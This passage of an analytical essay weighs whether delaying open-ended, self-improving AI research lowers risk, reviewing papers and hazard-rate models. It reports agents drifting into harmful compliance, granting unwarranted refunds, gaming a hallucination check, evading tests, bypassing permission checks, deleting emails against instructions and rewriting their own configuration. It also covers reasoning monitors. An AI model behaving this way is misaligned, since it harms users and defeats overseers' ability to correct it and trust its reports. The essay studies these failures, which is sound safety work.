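However far ahead we look, an open-ended system will later produce something that seems even less likely. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that makes scientific discoveries, most of them harmless but one a step towards a dangerous biological agent. Someone judging the system today can't say which discoveries it will make, so their judgement may not cover them.

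The derivation has a small mistake. With the usual ways of measuring loss, a higher loss means a lower probability for any single output, but a higher average loss doesn't always mean a lower average probability. Suppose the observer gives the earlier output a probability of 0.5 every time, for an average loss of about 0.69, and gives the later output 0.99 half the time and 0.03 the other half. The later output's average loss is much higher, at about 1.76, but its average probability is also slightly higher, at 0.51. The argument can avoid this by using loss throughout.

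A more serious problem is that unlikely outputs need not be harmful. The usual way to calculate risk is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do, and add up the results:

risk = Σ p(a) × h(a)

The novelty argument concerns how probable one observer thinks an output is, which doesn't tell us how harmful the output would be. A program that composed ever stranger music would keep producing novel outputs and hurt nobody, and a surprising discovery from an automated laboratory could as easily be a vaccine as a weapon. The argument establishes danger only if we also assume that the system is searching a space that contains serious harms and that its outputs can reach the world before anybody checks them.

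The inequality also doesn't describe the failure that people fear most, which is a system that passes a safety check and later turns out to be dangerous. Let r(t, T) be the harm that an observer with knowledge up to time t expects from the output at time T, and let ε be the most harm that a regulator will accept. A hidden failure is then

r(t, T) ≤ ε < r(T, T)

Harm is hidden when an inspector at time t approves an output that someone who had seen it would not approve. Describing this formally requires two different states of knowledge, but Sheth and colleagues use the same observer, with the same knowledge, for the earlier and later outputs. Replacing probability with expected harm in their inequality would describe an inspector who already expects later outputs to be worse. That inspector could refuse to approve the system, so the harm would not be hidden.

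Novelty and learnability together don't imply that hidden failures will happen, because all of the observer's surprises could be harmless. Sheth and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that a safety evaluation may stop being valid as the system continues to adapt. That is plausible, and it means that a single approval shouldn't be permanent.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, offer a way to make the claim testable. They measure risk before and after each update, using the same outside evaluator, J*, and the same test environment, E*:

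change in risk = r(S_new; J*, E*) − r(S_old; J*, E*)

S_old and S_new are the system before and after the update. If the evaluator stays the same, a rise in the score reflects a change in the system. To find out whether updating caused the change, researchers would compare a copy of the system that keeps updating with an identical copy that has updates switched off.

They also measure how much the selection process itself favours dangerous changes, and so how far it departs from what the designer wants. Suppose a system proposes two updates, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. Choosing at random would give an average of 20%. If the system always chooses the more harmful update, perhaps because that update gets more work done, selection adds 10 percentage points of risk. A developer can calculate this only by recording the rejected updates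 as well as the accepted ones.

A fixed evaluator, however, can check only for failures that somebody has thought of. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that learns to modify the software that tests it, while the old tests still check for attempts to bypass a permission check. They recommend adding new tests, keeping the old ones, and scoring some versions of the system with both, so that a change in the tests isn't mistaken for a change in the system. This is sensible, but somebody still has to find the new failure first.

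### Can people keep up?

Learnability is the more hopeful half of the definition, because people who watch a system for longer predict it better and can correct a judgement that has gone out of date. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a week and its reviewers can study 100. The backlog grows by 900 every week and reaches 9,000 after ten weeks. If the system produced only 100 a week, the reviewers would keep up. This suggests limiting how fast the system runs, or holding its outputs back until someone has reviewed them, and neither requires research to stop.

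Learnability guarantees only that watching helps, though, and not that it helps enough. Recall that ℓ(t, T) measures how badly an observer with knowledge up to time t predicts the output at time T. Here are two simple ways it could behave:

ℓ(t, T) = T − t

ℓ(t, T) = T − t/2

Both cases meet the novelty and learnability conditions. In the first, an observer who has seen every output so far always predicts the next one with a loss of 1, so keeping up with the outputs is enough to stop the loss from growing. In the second, the same observer has a loss of 50 at the 99th output and 500 at the 999th. Each output teaches the observer something, but the system changes faster than the observer learns. The definition doesn't determine which case applies to real systems, so that is an empirical question.

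Human memory also limits how much people can understand. Hughes and colleagues imagine somebody reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. Eventually the reader forgets earlier ones, and an article about the chain rule is harder to follow without remembering what a derivative is. From then on, having read more articles no longer helps with new ones. Science gets around this by compressing knowledge into theories and sharing it among many people, and an open-ended system might help by explaining its own work. But its explanations would have to improve as it got better at producing things.

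If people lost track of such a system, it would no longer count as open-ended for them, because its outputs would no longer be learnable. Hughes and colleagues use this to argue that a good open-ended system must help its human observers keep up with it. But a regulation that covered only systems that are open-ended to humans would have a loophole, because it would stop applying just when humans no longer understood the system.

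*Hyperagents* also raises concerns about speed, warning that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". The researchers ran their experiments in isolated containers with limits on time and computation, and recorded every change to the code. They expect such safeguards to become strained or unworkable as the systems improve. They also warn that an agent may find ways to raise its score without getting better at the real task, which would leave people with complete records but a misleading measure of success.

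### Clune's warnings

In 2019, Clune listed the dangers of the AI-generating path while urging more people to take it. Clune worried most that the method deliberately tries to start a runaway process that leads to intelligence greater than our own. Clune thought this unlikely soon and expected warning signs. But if such intelligence did emerge suddenly, researchers might recognise it only afterwards, so they would need a way to steer it before they knew that one was necessary.

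Clune also thought that AI from this path was less likely to share human values. Researchers have less control over what an algorithm generates than over a machine they build piece by piece, and some ways of speeding up the algorithm could make the results more harmful. A researcher who copied the competition of natural evolution might get an AI that is good at violence and deception, because those traits helped it win in its simulated world. This could happen by accident, or on purpose if a company believed that brutal competition was the fastest route to general AI and cared more about getting there first than about the danger.

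Today's systems are less exposed to this problem than the ones Clune had in mind. Clune described an algorithm that starts from almost nothing, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve start from language models that have learned from human writing and have usually had some training in how to behave. Clune suggested in the same paper that learning from human data might make an AI better at communicating with people and understanding them. An AI that understands human values won't necessarily share them, but it has a better starting point than one that begins in a simulated environment.

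Clune also warned that an AI-generating algorithm is more likely to produce "a very large black box", whereas engineers who assemble a machine from parts will probably know roughly what each part does. But he added that neural networks were already very hard to understand in 2019, and that larger ones with many interacting pieces might be so opaque that any extra opacity from the AI-generating path would make no difference.

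Today's leading models learned nearly everything from data, so the conventional alternative to open-ended learning is also a black box. Some open-ended systems are easier to inspect than these models. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, leaves its language model unchanged and rewrites ordinary code, which a programmer can read line by line.

The worry becomes stronger if open-ended search starts inventing new kinds of neural network. Ecoffet and colleagues note that interpretability methods often need a lot of manual work and suit particular architectures. Neuroscientists still can't fully explain the human brain after generations of study, and a search that kept producing unfamiliar designs could leave researchers with a similar problem every few weeks. Clune observed that safety depends most on how well people understand powerful AI around the time it first arrives, not on what they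 might work out many years later.

Clune gave three reasons for publishing anyway: new technology usually does more good than harm, society is better off knowing about the risks, and people were unlikely to leave the fastest path to AI unexplored. Clune conceded that this technology might be an exception to the first reason and that intelligent people disagreed with the decision. A separate ethical concern is that evolution caused enormous animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and an algorithm that copied it might make simulated creatures suffer too, if they can feel.

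### A difference of degree

Alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised Ecoffet and colleagues' paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115* in 2020, was not convinced that open-ended search needed a separate kind of safety work. Shah expected it to need much the same work as powerful AI built by ordinary deep reinforcement learning, with "differences in difficulty, not differences in what problems qualitatively need to be solved".

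Ecoffet and colleagues' own framework supports Shah here. They adapted its three levels from earlier work on AI safety in general, and the levels easily fit an ordinary language model, which has every gap between them that evolution illustrates. Its developers want it to be helpful and honest, its training rewards answers that graders approve of, and the model may end up pursuing something else.

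Sheth and colleagues take the opposite view, comparing general AI safety with open-ended AI safety. They describe ordinary systems as having fixed objectives, facing limited changes in their surroundings and needing evaluation only once or at intervals. Open-ended systems, in their account, have no fixed objective, keep creating new surroundings for themselves without limit and need constant evaluation.

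The argument that open-ended systems are harder to steer because they lack a fixed objective applies best to pure cases such as novelty search. A fixed objective helps people predict what a system will do. Anybody could have predicted that AlphaGo's moves would tend to win, even though no professional could have foreseen all of them. The same is true of AlphaEvolve and, to a large extent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, because people chose the scores that guide them. The argument therefore mostly does not apply to the open-ended systems that have added the most capability so far. Ordinary AI has also become more like open-ended systems, since developers replace models every few months and give agents lasting memory.

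Conventional research can also move too fast for human reviewers. If AI is speeding up that research at Anthropic as much as METR estimates, reviewers there have more to check each month and could fall behind even without an open-ended algorithm.

Gong and colleagues offer a better candidate for a difference in kind, describing two coding agents that each find a way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and forgets it, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a good score, and applies it in later tasks. A model that trains on those tasks may learn the same workaround. If the agent then changes the procedure that decides which skills it may save, the error affects every later update. A failure in such a system can therefore alter the process that would otherwise have corrected it. *Hyperagents* shows that such changes to the process can have wide effects. When the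 researchers took agents trained on other tasks and gave them a new one, grading mathematics, nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements rather than the part that does the tasks.

This answers Shah, but it applies to self-modifying systems rather than open-ended ones, and the two groups only partly overlap. Advocates who rely on it would have to argue for delaying a different set of projects, including some at the largest AI companies.

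Advocates of a slowdown could instead accept that the difference is one of degree and argue that it is large. Shah's view partly supports them, because if the problems are the same, alignment work on ordinary models should carry over to open-ended ones, and the time gained by a delay would be useful. But to show that the difference is large, they would need to compare an open-ended system with a conventional one that performs equally well on the same tasks. They would measure how often each does something its developers did not intend, how early the developers notice, and how much effort it takes to correct. There are theoretical reasons to expect the open-ended system to do worse, but they don't show how much worse.

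## What have experiments shown about steering self-directed systems?

Evolving software was surprising its makers long before anyone connected it to a language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 paper by Joel Lehman, Clune and several dozen colleagues, collects examples from their field. Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to move fast, and some evolved into tall towers that picked up speed by falling over. To stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, Charles Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying while they were in it.

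Ecoffet and colleagues cite the collection to show that a search can satisfy a measure in ways its designers didn't want. But nobody counted the runs that went as intended, so we can't tell from these stories how common such surprises are. In both cases, the trouble also came from a rule the researchers had fixed in advance, and having a fixed rule isn't what makes open-ended search different.

Newer experiments use agents, meaning language models that can take actions such as running code or sending email. A self-updating agent also changes itself as it works, by saving notes, writing tools or retraining its own model. Most of the experiments test whether the agent still refuses harmful requests after these changes, which is easy to measure but is only one part of steerability.

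### Agents that drift

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful drift in four parts of an agent: its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its memory, its tools, and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on real software bugs and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then sent it harmful coding requests, with and without those notes in its prompt. In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds searching for the sequence of steps that scored best on programming exercises. The winning sequence produced three answers and combined them. Although it looked harmless, the combining step favored detailed answers, which tend to be more harmful when the request is harmful.

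| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The researchers tried to fix each agent with a one-line instruction. They told the first to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and the second to consider safety when combining answers. Both instructions helped, but neither fully restored the agent's original behavior.

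Another test followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It concluded that refunds earned high ratings and began handing them out.

The researchers also wrote 40 sets of misleading memories by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned praise before, even though it was bad for the customer or the company. Without the memories, none of the models did so. Misleading memories can therefore lead an agent to make harmful choices, but the test did not measure how often an agent would collect such memories by itself.

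To test tool reuse, Shao and colleagues gave agents two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was riskier and gave it a chance to reuse that tool. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. But language models also write insecure code for one-off jobs, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much harm comes from reuse.

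That problem affects the whole study, because comparing an agent before and after it updates itself can't separate the effect of the update from that of anything else that changed at the same time. For example, a coding agent with a page of extra notes in its prompt might refuse less often just because the prompt is longer.

### Separating the update from everything else

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested that possibility. Their agents collected notes only from harmless tasks, either browsing websites or doing simulated household chores, and their underlying models never changed. All seven models then carried out more harmful requests than before, on all three benchmarks. For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. These are the results for harmful browsing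 requests:

| Model | Carried out, before | Carried out, with notes | Carried out, with extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

A longer prompt made almost no difference, so the content of the notes must have caused the decline. The notes described how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Agents carried out more harmful requests as they retrieved more notes at once.

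Some of the decline, however, came from agents becoming more competent. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which an agent went from a safe response to an unsafe one. In some of them, the agent had already tried to carry out the request and failed, and the notes had just taught it the right output format. These made up 18% to 39% of the cases on the household tests, depending on the model. An agent that is too incompetent to do harm isn't under better control than a capable one, and any method that made it more capable would have had the same effect.

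*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that keeps updating itself with an identical copy that can't, as Gong and colleagues recommend. The agents were personal assistants to a fictional user whose email, calendar, bank records and health records filled 89 linked files. Each agent first did a series of ordinary tasks that rewarded it for being quick or thorough, then tasks in which the same habits could do harm, such as by revealing private details to the wrong person. One agent wrote itself a tool that hid sensitive information only when asked to.

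The updating agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, against 35.7% for their frozen copies. But they behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 safety tests, and the copies never did. The copies' lack of failures is largely a result of the test design, because the researchers started with tests that the frozen copy had passed, then reworded each one to find versions on which only the updating agent failed.

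Counting every version of every test the researchers tried gives a fairer figure. The updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the frozen copies failed 833, or 24%. Both failed on the same 591 versions, which account for more than half of the updating agents' failures. On another 242 versions, only the frozen copies failed. The gap of eight percentage points is too large to be chance, but it probably overstates the effect, because the search targeted this difference.

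The result fits Shah's view that self-directed systems differ from ordinary ones in degree, because updating made an existing problem about a third more common in tests designed to bring it out.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning reusable skills. Learning made the agents more useful in 15 combinations and made them do more harm on malicious tasks in 17. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, later retrieved one in 19, and did harm with it in a new session in 15. Developers could intervene at each of these steps. But the agents' experience included malicious tasks, so the results are better evidence of what an attacker could achieve than of drift in normal use.

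In all the memory and skill experiments so far, the agents modified themselves, but people chose the tasks and nothing rewarded the agents for novelty. The results are therefore evidence more about self-modification than about open-endedness.

### Training on tasks that the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (2025) comes much closer to open-ended learning. It describes a method in which one language model both invents and solves programming puzzles. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then gets two of these three pieces and has to work out the third. In a harder version, it has to reconstruct a program from examples of what the program does. The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

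The researchers built in one safeguard, which rejects any puzzle that uses certain software packages that could damage the computer. But they also found worrying reasoning in a model they had trained from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. While making up a puzzle, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The paper calls this the "uh-oh moment" and mentions several similar passages.

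This is weak evidence of a hidden goal. The paper doesn't report how often the passages appeared. Language models are trained on a lot of fiction about scheming machines, and a small model can produce a line from such a story without acting on it. The researchers also didn't look for similar passages in models trained on puzzles written by people.

Shao and colleagues tested other models trained by this method, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, and found that they became less safe on every benchmark. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and checked safety every ten, they found a gradual decline, unlike the sudden change in the customer service agent. The puzzles contained nothing harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

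However, training on puzzles written by people might have had the same effect. As Das and colleagues note, earlier work has found that ordinary training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. To show that the self-set tasks were the cause, researchers would have to train two identical copies of a model, one on its own puzzles and the other on human-written ones, and run the same safety tests on both.

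The models needed for that experiment already exist. *Absolute Zero* compares its Llama model with one that other researchers had trained from the same starting point on mathematics problems. On tests of coding and mathematics, the original model averaged 16.0, the model trained on self-set puzzles 19.2, and the model trained on mathematics problems 20.5. The two trained models are almost exactly what a test of the second premise requires, because they have the same origin and similar capability but learned from tasks with different sources. However, the paper compares only their capability.

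The Darwin Gödel Machine offers a second opportunity, since its designers also ran it without the archive. Comparing how safely the two versions behaved would separate the effect of open-ended search from that of self-modification, but *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the paper that describes the system, compares them only on coding.

Das and colleagues compared updating agents with frozen ones, and Zhao and colleagues compared real notes with filler. Neither study compared open-ended training with training towards a fixed objective. The most important part of the second premise, that open-ended methods reduce steerability more than other routes to the same capability, therefore remains largely untested.

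### A perfect score without the result

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also describes an attempt to use the system to make a language model more reliable. In very long conversations, the model sometimes claimed to have run a software tool, and even made up the tool's output, when it had run nothing. Each new agent received a score of up to 2 for avoiding this, based on three tasks, and the system ran for 150 rounds.

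One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications by satisfying the check without fixing the fault it was meant to measure. Another agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. The designers found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see the scoring code. They hid the code, but some gaming continued.

The case is a good example of a system that is hard to steer, but it doesn't count against open-endedness in particular, because the agent gamed a fixed target, as Sims's falling towers did. The paper attributes this to optimising a numerical measure. A search with no target would have no score to game, though its designers would also have no simple way to tell whether it was doing anything useful.

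The archive, the open-ended part of the system, arguably helped. It kept both agents, so the designers could inspect them and prefer the honest one. A conventional search that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded the better solution. But the system favours high scorers when it chooses which agents to build on, so the gaming agent was also more likely to have descendants.

### Moltbook

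Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit on which only AI agents can post, launched in late January 2026. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant with lasting memory. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that the agents formed groups in the first two days, institutions in the next two, and forms of government and religion soon after, but concludes that much of this was an "illusion of sociality".

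*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days. Most comments replied directly to a post, and long conversations were rare. Agents publicly posted passwords and the keys to online accounts. The paper also summarises other studies of the site, one of which found that agents drifted from the roles their owners had given them towards whatever attracted votes.

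Moltbook is nevertheless a poor experiment on self-directed systems, because nobody knows which behaviour came from the agents and which from their owners. Activity peaked during business hours in Europe and North America, which suggests that people were prompting many of the posts. Other analyses that Brach and colleagues cite suggest that a large share of the site's reported 1.5 million accounts may have come from one source.

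Brach and colleagues ran one controlled experiment. They trained a language model on the Moltbook posts and, separately, trained the same model on an equal amount of text from Reddit. The model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7% with the Moltbook posts and to 21.4% with the Reddit text, so ordinary forum posts accounted for about 85% of the decline. With lighter training, the Reddit version did slightly worse than the Moltbook one. The tests of the Absolute Zero models lacked this kind of control.

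Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim. They say that no society of agents can keep improving itself, stay completely isolated from people, and remain safe. Let π* stand for the human standard of safe behaviour and Θₜ for the state of all the agents after t rounds of training on their own output. Since the agents receive nothing from outside, each state depends only on the one before, and a standard result in information theory gives

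I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Here *I* measures how much can be learned about the standard from the agents' state. This quantity can never rise, so the agents can't recover lost information on their own.

The inequality doesn't prove that the agents will lose anything, because the two sides can be equal. Strictly, it also requires an uncertain standard, since I is always zero for one that is fixed and known. But Wang and colleagues suggest a plausible way for losses to happen. Agents that learn from their own output rarely see unusual situations, so nothing in their training maintains safe behaviour there, and they could forget it after enough rounds.

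This argument depends on isolation rather than open-endedness. It would apply equally to a model that trained on its own answers in pursuit of one fixed goal, and it would stop applying if people occasionally corrected the agents. Moltbook was never isolated in this sense. The paper therefore supports continued supervision more than it supports delaying open-endedness research.

### Two incidents with OpenClaw

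Sheth and colleagues describe two cases from outside the laboratory. In the first, reported by the *San Francisco Standard*, a user had told an OpenClaw agent working on an email inbox to ask before doing anything. When its working memory filled up, the agent compressed the conversation and lost that instruction. It began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

They take the other case from a guide to OpenClaw's permissions on a site called CrewClaw. An agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. If the account is accurate, it is rare evidence of how long drift can go unnoticed in everyday use.

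Only the second incident involves an agent that changed its own instructions. The first agent forgot a rule during an ordinary task, which could happen to any agent that works for long enough. Each incident also comes from a single report, one of them a how-to guide rather than an investigation. OpenClaw reportedly had more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, so two cases can show that such failures are possible but not how often they happen.

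Agents with fixed tasks also behaved in unplanned ways in 2026. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such case, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Unplanned behavior alone therefore doesn't distinguish open-ended systems from agents with fixed tasks.

### Attempts to keep agents safe

Several experiments found ways to limit the damage. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 harmless ones. It caught about nine in ten when the drift was in the agent's instructions or memory, but only 55% when the drift was in a tool, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool's code was at fault. A monitor that also read the tools' code might catch more of these.

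Zhao and colleagues let agents remember the requests they had refused as well as those they had completed. The agents then carried out fewer harmful requests but also began to refuse harmless ones. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, agents searched online for useful software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best model rejected only 7% of these programs, but it rejected 69% once the researchers told it to check whether a program was safe. This suggests that much of the original failure came from the lack of that instruction.

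Some results suggest that self-direction can also serve safety. The agent that scored 1.67 in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment found real ways to reduce invented tool use, and the experiment's designers suggest that such systems also select for safety. In the *SEABench* tests, only the frozen copy failed on 242 versions. Some of these may be cases where an update made the agent more careful, though random variation between runs would also produce some.

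These results show partial recovery, but they don't show that a system stays safe as it keeps changing. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether a repaired agent stays repaired once it starts learning again. Deleting a bad memory may not be enough if the agent has already used it to write a tool, and then used that tool to write a procedure. It is harder to show that a repair works than that an attack works, because one example is enough for an attack, while a repair has to be checked everywhere the old behavior might return.

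### From small experiments to large systems

The experiments support only the fairly narrow conclusion that agents tend to refuse fewer harmful requests when they save what worked and reuse it without any safety check. This holds across several benchmarks and models from several companies, and Zhao and colleagues' control makes the effect hard to explain away. It is reasonable to expect the same problem in a larger system that learns the same way.

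It is much harder to say whether the problem grows with capability. In Zhao and colleagues' browsing tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet started out safest and its safety fell the least, by five percentage points compared with 12 to 16 for the others. In the *SEABench* safety tests, GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30% of the time and Kimi K2.5 failed 61%. But among the seven models that Shao and colleagues gave misleading memories, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst despite being one of the most capable, and GPT-5 did best. How companies train their models seems to matter at least as much as how capable the models are.

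Small samples also give little evidence about rare events. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents that the system produced, but its main run on real software bugs created only 80. If each new agent had a 3.7% chance of being harmful, a run of 80 would still produce no harmful agents about one time in twenty, so the result can't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, 300,000 agents would include about 11,000 harmful ones. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 80 agents descend from one another and aren't independent samples.

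The harms in these studies are mostly the kind a careless assistant would cause, such as leaked personal details, insecure code and unwarranted refunds. None of the systems had the ability or the opportunity to do anything catastrophic, and the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine ran it in an isolated environment with strict time limits. A system that could redesign and retrain its own model might drift in the same way or in a new way, and tests of assistants with notebooks can't show which.

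The most serious limit of these experiments may be their short duration. Das and colleagues gave their agents only a handful of tasks in which to change. Zhao and colleagues ran some of theirs for more than 800 steps, and safety was still declining at the end. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent showed no sign of trouble for 50 rounds, so it would have passed a test that ended there.

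## When does delaying one line of research lower total risk?

Even if open-ended systems turn out to be much harder to steer than conventional ones, postponing them makes people safer only if alignment and interpretability would gain from the extra time, which is the third premise. Economists have recently modeled how large that gain would have to be.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

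These models measure danger with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time. If H is the cumulative hazard over some period, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, as with asteroid strikes or nuclear war. Step risk, also called transition risk, comes with an advance, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. An open-ended system would probably carry both, because it has more chances to drift the longer it runs, and each new version might do something that nobody has tested.

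Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose developing a system takes ten months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.2 in total. The cumulative hazard is 0.3, and the chance of catastrophe is about 26%. If development takes twenty months instead, the total state hazard doubles, the step hazard stays the same, and the chance rises to 33%. Now suppose the developers instead wait ten months before starting, and safety researchers use the wait to find methods that halve every later hazard. Waiting adds at most 0.1 to the cumulative hazard and development adds 0.15, so the chance falls to at most about 22%, entirely because of what the researchers learned.

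McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. By those estimates, a delay reduces total risk as long as the other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could have prevented add less than one point a year. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points a year, but new technologies such as synthetic biology could add much more. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, and the conclusion depends on the one-point figure.

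### A model in which safety has to be learned

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single laboratory that chooses how to divide its computing power among paying customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at the speed

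dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^½

K is the laboratory's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by an AI of capability F, and it increases tenfold over the period.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, at the speed

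dS/dt = σ × y(s)

The number σ is how much knowledge a month of ordinary safety work produces when safety gets 5% of the computing power. The function y(s) increases with the safety share s, but with diminishing returns. Raising the share 20-fold, from 5% to 100%, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

The hazard rate, λ, combines the two:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

A laboratory incurs state risk h(F) every month it operates a model of capability F, and step risk k(F) for each unit of capability it gains, however quickly. Each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge, S, halves both risks. If S never grows, a slower laboratory accumulates more state risk because it spends more months at every level of capability, but its total step risk is the same.

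Gan's inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimated that at full speed the period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, which is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. It also estimated that a government cap on each company's risk, based on outside assessments, would cut the chance to about 40%. Gan treated that reduction as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculated that each month of ordinary safety work would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard to produce it.

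Nobody has measured this figure. Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research that makes a pause help, so the model isn't evidence that a pause would help. It can still show what else follows if the forecasters are right, and what happens if they are wrong.

One useful result is a simple test of whether an extra month is worth taking. The net hazard that a month of pause saves is

m × A − w

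where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of standing still. At the start of the period this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The benefit is large because today's model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. After month 15.9, the value is negative. The existing model is dangerous by then, and little is left for new knowledge to protect.

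The best timing can change if stronger models make safety research more productive, an argument Gan takes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). This alone does not change the best start in Gan's scenario. But if safety research also becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to later models, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is after about nine months. The gain is small, with risk falling to 27% instead of 30%.

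### What a monthly limit on risk would take

The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the existential risk that each company may incur, for example to 1% a month. Gan uses a similar ceiling of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is about 57 times the ceiling and would make a catastrophe about 94% likely within a month.

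Cutting the hazard by a factor of 57 takes ln 57, or about 4.05, units of safety knowledge. If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, it learns 0.236 units a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months. Gan also assumes that a rival would catch up after about a year of delay, which sets a deadline of 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan estimates, no policy can both keep the hazard under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

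Gan found one policy that keeps both, provided the productivity is at least 0.69 times the estimate. For 12 months, the laboratory puts everything into safety research and capability stands still. By then, its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity that works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. At the estimated productivity, it is 2%. Gan does not show that this policy is the best possible. It is also expensive, since customers receive nothing for two and a half years.

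The same year of delay has very different effects depending on how the laboratory uses it. These are the chances of catastrophe in Gan's scenario at the estimated productivity:

| Use of a delay of about 12 months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 75% |
| Pause research in month 10 and give all computing power to customers | 63% |
| Slow down only when the hazard reaches the ceiling | 64.5% |
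| Pause capability research in month 1.5 and move its computing power to safety | 20% |
| Put everything into safety first, then repeat the original schedule | 2% |

The ceiling does so little because it limits the risk in each month, not the total. Thirty months at the ceiling would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. A policy of delaying open-endedness research therefore has to include the extra alignment work. A delay that stops one group of researchers without giving another group more people or computers resembles the weaker rows of the table.

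In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a laboratory can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without slowing capability research, by taking computing power from customers and doing most of the extra safety work early. For the same loss to customers, the best rule tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. This supports Sandberg's preference for speeding up safety over holding back danger, at least for a modest budget. But a 51% chance is still terrible, and the policies in Gan's model that bring it below 10% all involve delay.

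### When slowing down raises the risk

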